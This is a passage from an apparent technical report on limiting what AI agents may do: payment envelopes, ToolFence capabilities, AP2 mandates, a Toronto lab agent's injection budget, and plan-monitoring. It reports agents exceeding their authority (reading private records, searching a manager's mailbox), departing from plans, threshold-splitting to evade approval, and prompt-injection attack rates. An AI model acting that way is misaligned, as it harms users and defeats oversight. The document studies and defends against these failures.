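The translation α must not leave anything out. If "repeat monthly" creates twelve payments from one call, α has to count all twelve. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should have an explicit description of its possible effects, which developers would need to update when the tool's behaviour changes. They say software can check the condition if the policy and these descriptions use a suitably restricted language and the agent has no way around the controls. An agent that can also pay through the bank's website would break the last requirement.

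### The worst permitted outcome

A designer can judge an envelope by the most harm it permits. For this calculation, suppose an attacker controls the amounts in the Northwind run:

| Limits in force | Most the agent can pay |
|---|---|
| €2,500 per payment | No maximum |
| €2,500 per payment, four payments | €10,000 |
| €2,500 per payment, four payments, €5,000 in all | €5,000 |

The user expects to pay about €4,370. Without the budget, the other limits together would let the agent spend more than twice that, even though each limit looks reasonable. The budget keeps the agent from exceeding the expected amount by more than €630.

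The budget also catches some mistakes that the other limits miss. If Northwind's €980 invoice appears twice, paying everything on the list would take only four payments, all of ordinary size, but the total of €5,350 would exceed the budget.

However, a budget can lead the software to block the wrong payment. If the agent pays €1,240 and then €980 twice, it has spent €3,200, and the software blocks the genuine invoice for €2,150. The rule of one payment per delivery would have blocked the second €980 payment instead. The software can also add up all the planned payments before making any of them and, if the total is over the budget, ask the user how to proceed.

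### Limits that combine badly

Separate limits on separate fields permit every combination of the permitted values. Suppose the user agrees to pay Northwind's courier, Halden Freight, the €150 that one invoice mentions. The designer adds Halden to the permitted payees and leaves the limit at €2,500. The envelope now allows a payment of €2,500 to Halden, which nobody would have approved. If the designer also keeps a separate list of permitted accounts, the agent can send Northwind's money to Halden's account. The solution is to list the combinations themselves:

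| Payee | Account | Most per payment | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwind Paper | Northwind's register entry | €2,500 | 4 |
| Halden Freight | Halden's register entry | €150 | 1 |

The same problem affects the receipts. An agent allowed to email any supplier in the register and attach any file from the payments folder can send Northwind another supplier's prices.

Payments that are each within a limit can also add up to too much over several calls. If the software asks the user only about payments above €1,000, an agent can avoid asking by splitting a payment of €1,800 in two. Kodathala and colleagues call this threshold splitting. By default, ASU requires a new approval once a user's agents exceed five actions (not counting reads) or $200 within ten minutes, and no existing grant can replace that approval. This stops a quick series of small payments, but an agent could still spread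 its payments over a longer period, so a task also needs a budget that doesn't reset.

### Agents that share a budget

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two items.

Agents that share a budget can still overspend it if they check the balance at the same moment. Suppose two agents share the €5,000 for Northwind and have spent €2,220, which leaves €2,780. One is about to pay the €2,150 invoice, and the other has found a fourth invoice for €1,900 that was also open at 9:00. If each checks the balance before the other pays, both find enough money and pay, and the total reaches €6,270.

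The software therefore has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step:

```
To reserve x euros, in one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + x > 5,000, refuse
    otherwise, add x to reserved

When the bank answers:
    paid       →  move x from reserved to spent
    not paid   →  remove x from reserved
    no answer  →  keep x in reserved until the outcome is known
```

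Now the first agent reserves €2,150, only €630 remains, and the software refuses the other payment.

Keeping the reservation when the bank doesn't answer matters because the payment may have gone through. An identifier that stays the same across retries helps prevent a duplicate payment only if the agent repeats the same request. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may instead change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. It might retry the €2,150 as two payments of €1,075, each of which would look new to the bank. With the original amount still reserved, neither payment fits in the remaining €630.

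### ToolFence's capabilities

A user who types "pay the open Northwind invoices" hasn't written an envelope, so somebody or something has to produce one. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use a language model for this. The model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and compiles the request into capabilities before the agent reads any outside text. For the Northwind payments, a capability might look like this:

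```
tool:       pay (effect: financial)
payee:      "Northwind Paper", from the user's request
account:    from the account field of the register lookup
amount:     from the amount field of the invoice
reference:  free
uses:       4
```

ToolFence gives each argument one of three bindings. An attested argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must appear in a named field of an earlier result. A free argument can have any value, and the model should use this binding only for arguments that don't affect who or what the call reaches.

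Before each call, ordinary software checks that a capability covers the tool and all its arguments, that the values match their bindings, and that the capability has a use left. It makes these checks and reserves the use in one indivisible step. If a named source hasn't run yet, the software refuses the call. A separate model can review a call that no capability covers.

None of these bindings is a range, so a ToolFence capability can't express "up to €2,500". Its budget also limits the number of calls, not the amount of money. With the capability above, a false amount of €9,800 on an invoice would pass, so a designer would still have to add both of the Northwind money limits.

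Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, a model from Alibaba, and averaged the attack results over six kinds of prompt injection:

| Qwen3-max on AgentDojo | No defence | ToolFence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeded | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 66.3% | 64.3% | 43.1% |
| Average time on a subset of 200 cases | 6.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |

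ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. Much of the difference arises because CaMeL uses a language model repeatedly to write and run its program, while ToolFence needs no model to authorise a call that matches a capability.

Another experiment measured what each check contributes. The researchers collected calls that an agent proposed during AgentDojo's banking tasks and added legitimate calls, calls made at the wrong stage of a task and repeats of calls whose uses had run out. The checks below are cumulative:

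| Checks in force | Unauthorised calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Tool | 89% |
| Tool and source | 85% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 45% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 6% |

No combination rejected a legitimate call. The drops show that a source rule can't replace a count, because a second payment to the right account, for an amount from the right invoice, passes every source check. The sizes of the drops depend on how many violations of each kind the researchers put in the test, so they don't show how common each kind would be in practice.

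### Mandates for an absent buyer

Payment companies face the same problem when a customer wants an agent to buy something later. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, is an open standard for such purchases. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

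Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the exact purchase. A user who won't be present signs an "open" mandate with constraints instead. The agent later finds a purchase that fits and signs a "closed" mandate with the actual values. The merchant checks the items against the user's constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. These checks must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to the agent.

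An open payment mandate can cover most of the Northwind envelope. ToolFence and ASU each leave out more of it:

| Part of the envelope | ToolFence | ASU grant | AP2 payment mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Attested values | Everything not freed | Any field the user fills in |
| Bounded fields | None | Amount; length of text | Amount range; payment date |
| Permitted lists | None | None | Payees; payment methods |
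| Count | Uses | Uses | Occurrences |
| Cumulative budget | None | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry | End of the task | Yes | Yes |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This resembles the reservation rule, because an attempt with an unknown outcome may have succeeded.

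The budget works only if the running total is tracked. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference software doesn't track it by itself. Unless the developer stores past spending and supplies it at each check, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if their sum exceeds it.

A limit can also be set in the wrong unit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A designer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

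### European rules for payment batches

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires European banks to tie a payer's approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. When the payer authenticates the payment, this produces a code specific to both, and changing either one makes the code invalid. For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees.

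For large batches of payments, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, says in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that a bank that identifies payees by account number must link the code to every payee's account number, and that changing, adding or deleting an account number invalidates the code. The payer must also be able to check the list of payees, according to the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*.

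For the three Northwind payments, the code would cover exactly €4,370 to one account. This works if the user approves after the agent has read the invoices, but not if any amounts are still unknown. Like separate limits, the wording also doesn't tie each payee to an amount, so swapping the amounts for Northwind and Halden Freight would change neither the total nor the list of payees. A bank may use other procedures for companies if the authorities consider them equally secure.

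When a customer pays for an online order by card, a supermarket may not know the final price until it has weighed the vegetables. The European Banking Federation asked whether the final charge could exceed the amount the customer had approved if the increase was within the customer's reasonable expectations. The European Banking Authority didn't accept this in its answer, *Dynamic linking*. The approval covers any amount up to the one the customer agreed to. For anything higher, the bank must ask the customer to authenticate again or decline the payment.

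The regulation also uses cumulative limits. A bank may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's previous payments since last authenticating total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Read literally, the €100 limit doesn't count the new payment, so the total could reach €130. With the same wording, the Northwind budget of €5,000 would allow spending of up to €7,500. AP2 avoids this by adding the requested amount to past spending before comparing the sum with the budget.

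### Wide limits and wrong values

Users may set limits too wide because they often don't know the amounts in advance, and a generous limit saves them from later questions. The simulations by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that this matters most for people who don't read carefully. When ASU offered grants, the success rate of the attack that redirects a payment to a new recipient fell from 20% to 0% for a simulated user who usually notices a changed recipient. For a simulated user who often approves without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval of a grant also covers its later uses. These figures depend on assumed error rates, but the mechanism would apply to real people.

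A model that writes the limits can make them too loose as well. Li, Cao and Xiao also tested attacks that spread their instructions over several records, so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded despite ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without it. The researchers attribute some of ToolFence's failures to permissions that were too broad.

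Tight limits are easier to accept if exceeding one leads to a question instead of a failed task. In AP2, for example, a merchant that can't tell whether a purchase satisfies the mandate can send the agent back to the user. With a Northwind budget of €5,000, the agent has to ask the user if a fourth invoice, for €1,900, is open. Raising the budget to €10,000 would avoid that question but double the possible loss. A company can also base the limits on past invoices so the user doesn't have to guess.

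Even a tight limit allows wrong values that fall within it. If the model misreads €1,240 as €1,420, the payment passes every test in the Northwind envelope. An attacker who knows the limits can also choose an amount just below them. With a source rule for the account, an overpayment goes to Northwind, which can return it, provided the account is right. In ToolFence's experiment on cumulative checks, all the unauthorised calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord".

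A limit can refer to another record instead of a fixed number. If the company has a purchase order for each delivery, the software can require the invoice to match the price on the order, and ask the user about any difference. That would catch the misread €1,240, but only if somebody recorded the purchase when placing the order.

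## A laboratory run under approved limits

A chemistry group in Toronto has run a real agent under limits broadly like those in the invented Northwind example. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which used the results of its earlier measurements to choose its next sample. A researcher approved the limits once, and at one point the agent worked for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher.

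The group wanted to know which oxidant, and how much of it, produces the most dye in a reaction that needs an oxidant to turn p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. The agent proposed the design, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the samples by hand. They tested six oxidant systems at four loadings (amounts relative to the p-toluidine) and added four controls, filling 28 wells (small containers in a plastic plate). Letters identify the oxidants and numbers identify the loadings, so well E4 held potassium permanganate at the highest loading.

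To measure a well, an instrument injects a tiny sample, separates its components and identifies them by their mass and the light they absorb. Every injection is a dependent step because the agent uses earlier results to decide which well to measure, whether to repeat a measurement and when to stop.

### What the researcher approved

The agent drafted the terms from the researcher's requirements and presented them on a card with buttons to approve or deny:

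| Term | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the well with the most product |
| Metric | How to score each well |
| Method | One fixed instrument procedure |
| Injection volume | How much of a sample to inject |
| Injection budget | At most 20 injections |
| Allowed wells | Which wells on the plate the agent could measure |

The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could run anything, and could turn it off at any time.

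These terms suit adaptive work because none of them depends on the order of the measurements, so the researcher didn't have to predict which well the agent would choose at each step. The terms also permitted only a small loss. The samples already existed and the agent couldn't start a new reaction, so at worst it would waste 20 injections and give a poor answer. Those injections would take five hours of instrument time at 15 minutes each, the figure Liu and colleagues use in their simulations.

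The metric mattered as much as the budget. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made far less dye than permanganate did. If the researcher had approved p-toluidine consumption as the metric, the agent could have obeyed every limit and still recommended the wrong oxidant.

### From a request to an injection

The language model can't operate the instrument directly. Each request to measure a well goes through four checks:

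1. **The agent's software, on the laboratory server,** checks the emergency stop, the execution switch and the approved terms. The campaign must be active, the well must be allowed and not already waiting, some of the budget must remain, and the method must match the approved one.
2. **The record system** confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use. It then creates a record for the measurement.
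3. **A service on the instrument's computer** reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own list of approved methods, and checks that the queue has room and the instrument is ready.
4. **A status check** straight after submission catches runs that fail to start.

The instrument's computer checks the method a second time but doesn't recheck the budget or the allowed wells, so those two limits depend on the software on the laboratory server.

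When a measurement finishes, a background program copies the result into the project, updates the campaign's records and starts a new turn for the agent. The agent analyses the result, records a score and chooses the next well. It reads the saved records at every turn instead of relying on its memory of the conversation, so the campaign can continue after the software restarts.

### Twenty injections and twelve refusals

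The agent made 20 injections during the campaign, 16 from wells not measured before and four repeats. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If it had needed approval for each well, the researcher would have had to answer 13 requests in that time or leave the instrument idle.

The software refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes:

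| Cause | Requests | Where the software stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

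Each refusal included an error message explaining the problem, and the agent adjusted. When it found execution disabled, for example, it posted its request in the project's chat for the researcher to review. The check for wells already in the queue stops the agent from using its budget twice on one measurement, much like reserving money before a payment.

The run shows that the software handled ordinary mistakes and scheduling conflicts. No request was refused for exceeding the budget or using a forbidden well or method, so the run didn't test whether the main limits would hold if the agent tried to break them. The run also had no attacker, although the agent could search the web and might have read injected text there. Nobody used the emergency stop. The checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous, which would matter more if the agent prepared its own reactions.

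The budget didn't cover every use of the instrument either. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, including 11 that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. The execution switch lets the agent submit single injections without a campaign. To limit total use, a designer should count these injections and campaign injections against the same budget.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. Permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and E4 was the best well. The best wells of three other systems reached only about 7% to 8% of E4's response and were too close to each other to rank reliably. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a comparison with a pure sample confirmed it.

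The agent flagged the two wells without usable data, B2 and C4, as probable sample-transfer failures. Spotting such failures matters in adaptive work because a false result can mislead every later choice. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a related Toronto project in which an agent searched for a liquid mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at a chosen angle. Its program recorded every failed attempt as 180°, a very bad score. After a failure at 60% ethanol, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20%, although the best result eventually came at about 50%. All eight were within the limits, so checking the limits would not have caught the problem.

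### Raising the limit from 20 to 30

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

The researcher was entitled to change the limit, and little was at stake. Ten more injections would have taken about two and a half hours, and the agent finished with exactly 20, so it never used them. But the episode shows that the budget check accepts whatever limit is in the campaign record, so anyone who can edit that record can give the agent a larger budget.

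The new request also changed the task. The researcher had approved a search for the best well, with the agent deciding which wells to measure. Now the agent had to measure them all and could choose only the order and the repeats. It had a larger budget but less discretion, and changing only the budget figure doesn't record the reduced discretion.

Other laboratory procedures record changes more clearly. For safety studies submitted to regulators, the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice (1998) require the study director to justify, sign and date any amendment and keep it with the plan. In the droplet project, the equipment turned out to be unable to make mixtures with more than about 50% ethanol. Möller and colleagues report that after the operator approved the change, the agent opened a new campaign with the lower limit and carried over the 13 valid results.

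### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

Because the agent had to measure every well, the physical run says little about how well it chooses. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards by replacing the instrument with a simulator. The agent, which used the model Claude Opus 5, selected a well as before, and the simulator returned the file that the real instrument had recorded for it. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets:

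| Injection budget | Campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically first measured E4 at about its seventh injection. If it had measured the wells in random order, it would have reached E4 at injection 14.5 on average. With a budget of eight or more injections, the agent identified E4 as the best well in all 14 campaigns, and it never named a winner it hadn't measured.

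However, random order is easy to beat on this plate. E4 has the highest loading of its oxidant, so a fixed schedule that began with the highest loading of each of the six systems would reach it by the sixth injection without a language model. That schedule suits this plate but might do badly on another. Liu and colleagues say that random selection isn't a fair baseline for comparing informed strategies, and they leave such comparisons to future work.

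The size of the budget also affected how the agent searched. With 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and didn't measure E4 until injection 21, even though its instructions told it to minimise injections and skip wells whose outcome it already knew. This was a single campaign, so it may not be typical. But if a generous budget does encourage an agent to be thorough, the person approving the budget should choose a number that fits the goal and keeps the possible waste acceptable. Liu and colleagues recommend stating in the objective whether the priority is to find the best condition quickly or to describe the whole plate.

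### Whether the agent spends the budget well

A limit on injections restricts how many the agent can waste, but it doesn't make the agent choose good ones. Other experiments give mixed evidence about how well language models choose.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also used Claude Opus 5, reports the most favourable result. A robot mixed dyes to match three target colours, with up to 48 attempts at each. The agent matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 attempts. Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method that fits a model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment, took 21 and 34 attempts on the first two and never matched the third. But the statistical method had to try 12 random mixtures before using its model to pick any, and the agent matched two of the targets in fewer than 12 attempts. Each method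 also had only one run per target.

Results were less encouraging in a broader comparison, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It tested five leading models on seven existing datasets, and none decisively beat the average statistical method. The models reacted too strongly to new results and kept choosing candidates similar to ones already tested, even when the aim was to explore.

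It is also unclear how much the Toronto agent relied on its results. A model may try permanganate early because its training data describe it as a strong oxidant. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) describes a test for this that shuffles the results so they no longer match the experiments. The older models in that study were insensitive to feedback. The replay did not include such a test. If the agent still reached E4 at about the seventh injection with shuffled files, its early success would be due more to prior knowledge than to the measurements.

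Agents can also repeat measurements too often or too rarely. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best of 160,000 simulated candidates. On one test landscape, three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tried, while another used only 14% this way and often picked a winner it had measured only once. All five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted rule did. The study did not test the model used in Toronto, where the agent used four of its 20 injections for repeats.

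The three models that repeated too much repeated less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, and two of them then made much better final choices on one set of real protein data. The Toronto agent could similarly see the registered wells and which ones it had already measured. A list of permitted values may therefore help an agent choose as well as restrict what it can do.

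## Stopping when the run departs from the plan

An agent can stay within its limits and still depart from the plan. This hardly mattered in the Toronto laboratory, where the researcher let the agent measure the wells in any order. But in the Northwind plan, the user approved particular steps and assumed certain facts. Monitoring software has to detect when those steps or facts change, and someone has to decide what happens to the half-finished work.

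### Three kinds of divergence

| Divergence | Northwind example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| In a value | The agent tries to pay €9,800 for an invoice of €980 | Before the call, compare its arguments with the approved values, sources and limits |
| In the steps | The agent pays without looking up the supplier | Before the call, compare the record of earlier calls with the plan |
| In a fact | The warehouse sends the paper back after the user approves the plan | Look the fact up again before the step that relies on it |

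A skipped step produces no call, so software that checks each call on its own can't detect it. The payment tool should run only if the record shows a register lookup earlier in the same run. If no later step depends on the skipped one, as with archiving, the software has to compare the record with the plan when the run ends.

Changed facts are harder to catch because they may not appear in any argument. A payment call, for example, doesn't include whether the company kept the paper. Zhou and Zhang mention a withdrawn approval, which can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. Software can recheck such a fact only if the plan lists it, and Felder and colleagues found that coding plans often depend on information they don't show. The planner should therefore write down what each consequential step relies on, such as "the warehouse has accepted this delivery".

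### Testing whether the rest of the plan can still work

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) addresses this problem with two programs that controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS wrote the plans, and PLANEX monitored the robot as it carried them out.

Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true for it to work. At any point in the plan, PLANEX can list the facts that must already be true for the remaining actions to reach the goal. The list leaves out anything those actions will bring about themselves. Fikes and colleagues call this list a kernel. For one Northwind invoice, the kernels would look like this:

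| Remaining steps | What must already be true |
|---|---|
| Pay, email, archive | The invoice is unpaid; the register has Northwind's account; the user has confirmed an email address |
| Email, archive | The payment succeeded; the bank returned a receipt; the user has confirmed an email address |
| Archive | The payment succeeded; the agent has sent the receipt |
| None | The agent has paid and archived the invoice and sent the receipt |

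Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal until it finds one that is true, then runs the first of the remaining actions. It can therefore skip steps that are no longer necessary and repeat ones that failed. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Fikes and colleagues considered replanning after every action too inefficient.

A kernel covers all the remaining steps, which is useful for payments. The payment call doesn't use the email address, but sending the receipt does, so the agent should check for the address before it pays.

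PLANEX can also change a step's arguments. In an imagined example, the robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX uses that box instead and continues. Payment software can't substitute accounts this way, because the plan might work with an account the user didn't approve. Repeating a failed step is also riskier, since it could pay an invoice twice. Payment software has to check whether the approval still permits the remaining steps, as well as whether they can still work.

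### How often agents depart from plans

The largest study of this question, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported bugs. (Felder and colleagues cite the study with 16,991 runs, probably from an earlier version.) The runs covered four models and eight variations of the instructions. The standard plan, which nothing forced the agent to follow, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the code and validate the fix.

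They scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

- **Coverage:** the share of planned phases that the agent carried out.
- **Order:** the share of planned phases that first appeared in the right order.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of kinds of unplanned phase.

An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the result without writing any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

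Three of the four models often skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps led to more successful fixes, but average compliance scores still ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful ones. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by an average of 13%.

Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Working without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Part of this was chance, but in the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then spend the run trying to pass it. The researchers therefore advise against treating strict compliance with the plan as a goal in itself.

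Agents also depart from instructions in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the changes coding agents made in public repositories with the instructions developers had written for them. Average compliance across 2,053 instructions was 59.8%. Agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never, so a company that tests an agent before relying on it could find many of the instructions the agent ignores.

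Both studies show that written instructions don't reliably control an agent. But neither involved a person approving a plan for a particular task, so they don't measure how often an agent breaks the terms of a specific approval.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 648 tasks has an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. An agent that exceeds its authority also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

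Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the models that completed the most tasks exceeded their bounds in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks, but only 40% within bounds. Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its bounds in 3% of runs, but completed only 27% of the tasks. At least one run completed the task within bounds on 86% of the tasks analysed, so staying within bounds was usually possible.

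These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Some of the bounds were also unwritten professional norms, and an agent might overstep less often if its grant states which records it may open.

For nearly every model, the most common violation was reading more than the task required, usually in the first half of a run. Payment software should therefore also check calls that read data, or the agent might open other suppliers' invoices for comparison. Agents tended to go beyond the requested goal later in the run, so the software should also end the agent's permission once the last planned step is complete.

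### A fourth invoice after three payments

Suppose the user has approved up to four payments to Northwind, up to a total of €5,000. The agent has paid three invoices for a total of €4,370. It then finds a fourth, for €900, that was open at 9:00 but had been filed by a clerk under another supplier. The payee, account, amount and number of payments are all within the limits, but the fourth payment would bring the total to €5,270. The software blocks it before the agent has emailed the receipts or archived anything.

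The agent could stop immediately. That would keep it from making further mistakes, but the three paid invoices would still be listed as open, and a colleague might pay them again.

The agent could instead finish the steps that the problem doesn't affect. The fourth invoice gives no reason to doubt the first three payments, so the agent can send their receipts and archive them. If the software had found that someone had changed Northwind's account in the register that morning, the earlier payments would be suspect too, and the agent should hold everything connected with them.

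The three payments were correct, so there is no reason to undo the completed work. If they had gone to a thief's account, it would make sense to ask the bank to recall them.

The best response is to finish the three paid invoices, hold the fourth and ask the user to amend the grant. If the user refuses or doesn't answer, the fourth invoice stays open.

The software also has to prevent partial payments. With €630 left in the budget, the agent could pay part of the €900 invoice without exceeding any limit. But the user agreed to pay whole invoices, so the approval should require each payment to match the full amount due.

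### Order and stopping points

A safe stopping point is one where the completed work still makes sense if the agent does nothing more. The Northwind run has one just before the first payment, when the agent has only read records. If the agent then pays, sends the receipt for and archives each of the three invoices before starting the next, it reaches another safe stopping point after each invoice. But if it makes all the payments first, it doesn't reach another until it has archived the last invoice.

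Irreversible steps should come as late as the plan allows, because each earlier step may reveal a reason not to take them. If the agent had looked for misfiled invoices before paying any, the user could have decided about all four together.

Software can enforce some of this. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions and holds back the irreversible ones until the group is ready to take effect. If something goes wrong before then, the system drops the held actions and tries to reverse those that have already run. For Northwind, it could hold all three payments until every invoice has passed its checks. But it can't hold a payment until after the receipt email, because the email needs the payment's receipt.

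Such a system has to know which actions are irreversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones.

### Compensating actions

A compensating action counteracts a step that has already run. The idea comes from the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long process into steps and gives each one a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, an agent system that prepares these actions when it builds the workflow. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

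| Northwind step | Compensating action | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an invoice | Move it back | Usually nothing |
| Email a receipt | Send a correction | Northwind may have read the first email |
| Pay an invoice | Ask for a refund | The company has to wait for Northwind to agree |

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments and messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't control them once they are sent. *Compensation* is therefore a better word than *undo* for these actions. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to roll back an agent's actions.

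Compensation can also fail because the agent doesn't know what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. An agent might also wrongly assume that a payment went through and ask Northwind to refund money it never received. The software should check the bank's record before it compensates.

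Choosing the compensating action is another source of error. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to find the compensating tool and its arguments, since the model may invent them. Writing both into the plan is safer.

Other people's work can also make a step harder to undo. Suppose a colleague includes an archived invoice in the monthly accounts before the agent moves it back. The accounts will still list the invoice as settled. The Five-Plane paper warns of the same problem when several agents act at once, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

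Researchers also disagree about whether compensation needs its own authorisation. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats it as a new operation that needs separate permission. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that permission for an action should include its compensating action, but acknowledges that this is contestable. Including it would let an agent clean up its earlier steps when the software blocks the next one, but injected text could fake a failure to make the agent reverse good work. Advance permission seems reasonable for moving an invoice back, but the agent should ask the user before requesting a refund.

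### Amending the grant

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built to check tool calls against permissions, has a procedure for adding a permission during a run. For the €900 invoice, a similar procedure would work like this:

1. The software blocks the payment and records it as a proposal, with the exact payee, account and amount. The proposal gives the agent no new authority.
2. A reviewer approves or rejects it.
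3. If the reviewer approves, the software adds permission for that payment, once.
4. The agent submits the payment again.
5. The software checks the new call like any other, reserves the permitted use and makes the payment.

The agent has to submit the call again because the situation may have changed during the review. The final check also ensures that the agent pays what the reviewer approved.

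ToolFence sends a call to review only if no permission covers it. If a call breaks the terms of an existing permission, ToolFence denies it and records the attempt. A designer who wants the user to decide about payments over the budget has to send those to review too.

The amendment should cover only the change that made it necessary. The user should approve one extra payment of €900, bringing the total to €5,270, rather than raise the budget to €6,000. The software should also save the amendment with the original approval, which the Toronto laboratory's software could not do.

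ToolFence's reviewer is a separate language model. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the review reduced task completion under attack from 44% to 36% and hardly changed the share of attacks that succeeded. Agents evidently need a way to request a missing permission. But using a model as the reviewer can lose much of what a person would bring to the decision.

The user set the €5,000 budget in order to hear about any spending above it. A model can correctly judge that paying the fourth invoice serves the user's request, but if it approves the extra €900, the budget no longer works as the user intended. The user may also have information the model lacks, such as that Northwind has promised a credit note. And attacks that spread their instructions over several records can mislead the model into approving too much.

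A mistaken approval may also affect later tasks. ToolFence saves the general form of each permission its reviewer approves, without the specific values, and can reuse that decision in other sessions. Reusing decisions halves the number of reviews but could repeat an overly broad approval. A model could reasonably approve an extra search of the invoice system, but the user should decide about extra spending.

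### False alarms and missed departures

People will learn to ignore a monitor that stops the run for every small difference. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, reduce this problem by matching the response to the seriousness of the departure. Their system, LivePlan, checks each step against fixed rules before it runs. It blocks serious departures, such as submitting a fix without validating it. If the agent only spends a long time in one phase, LivePlan lets it continue and adds advice.

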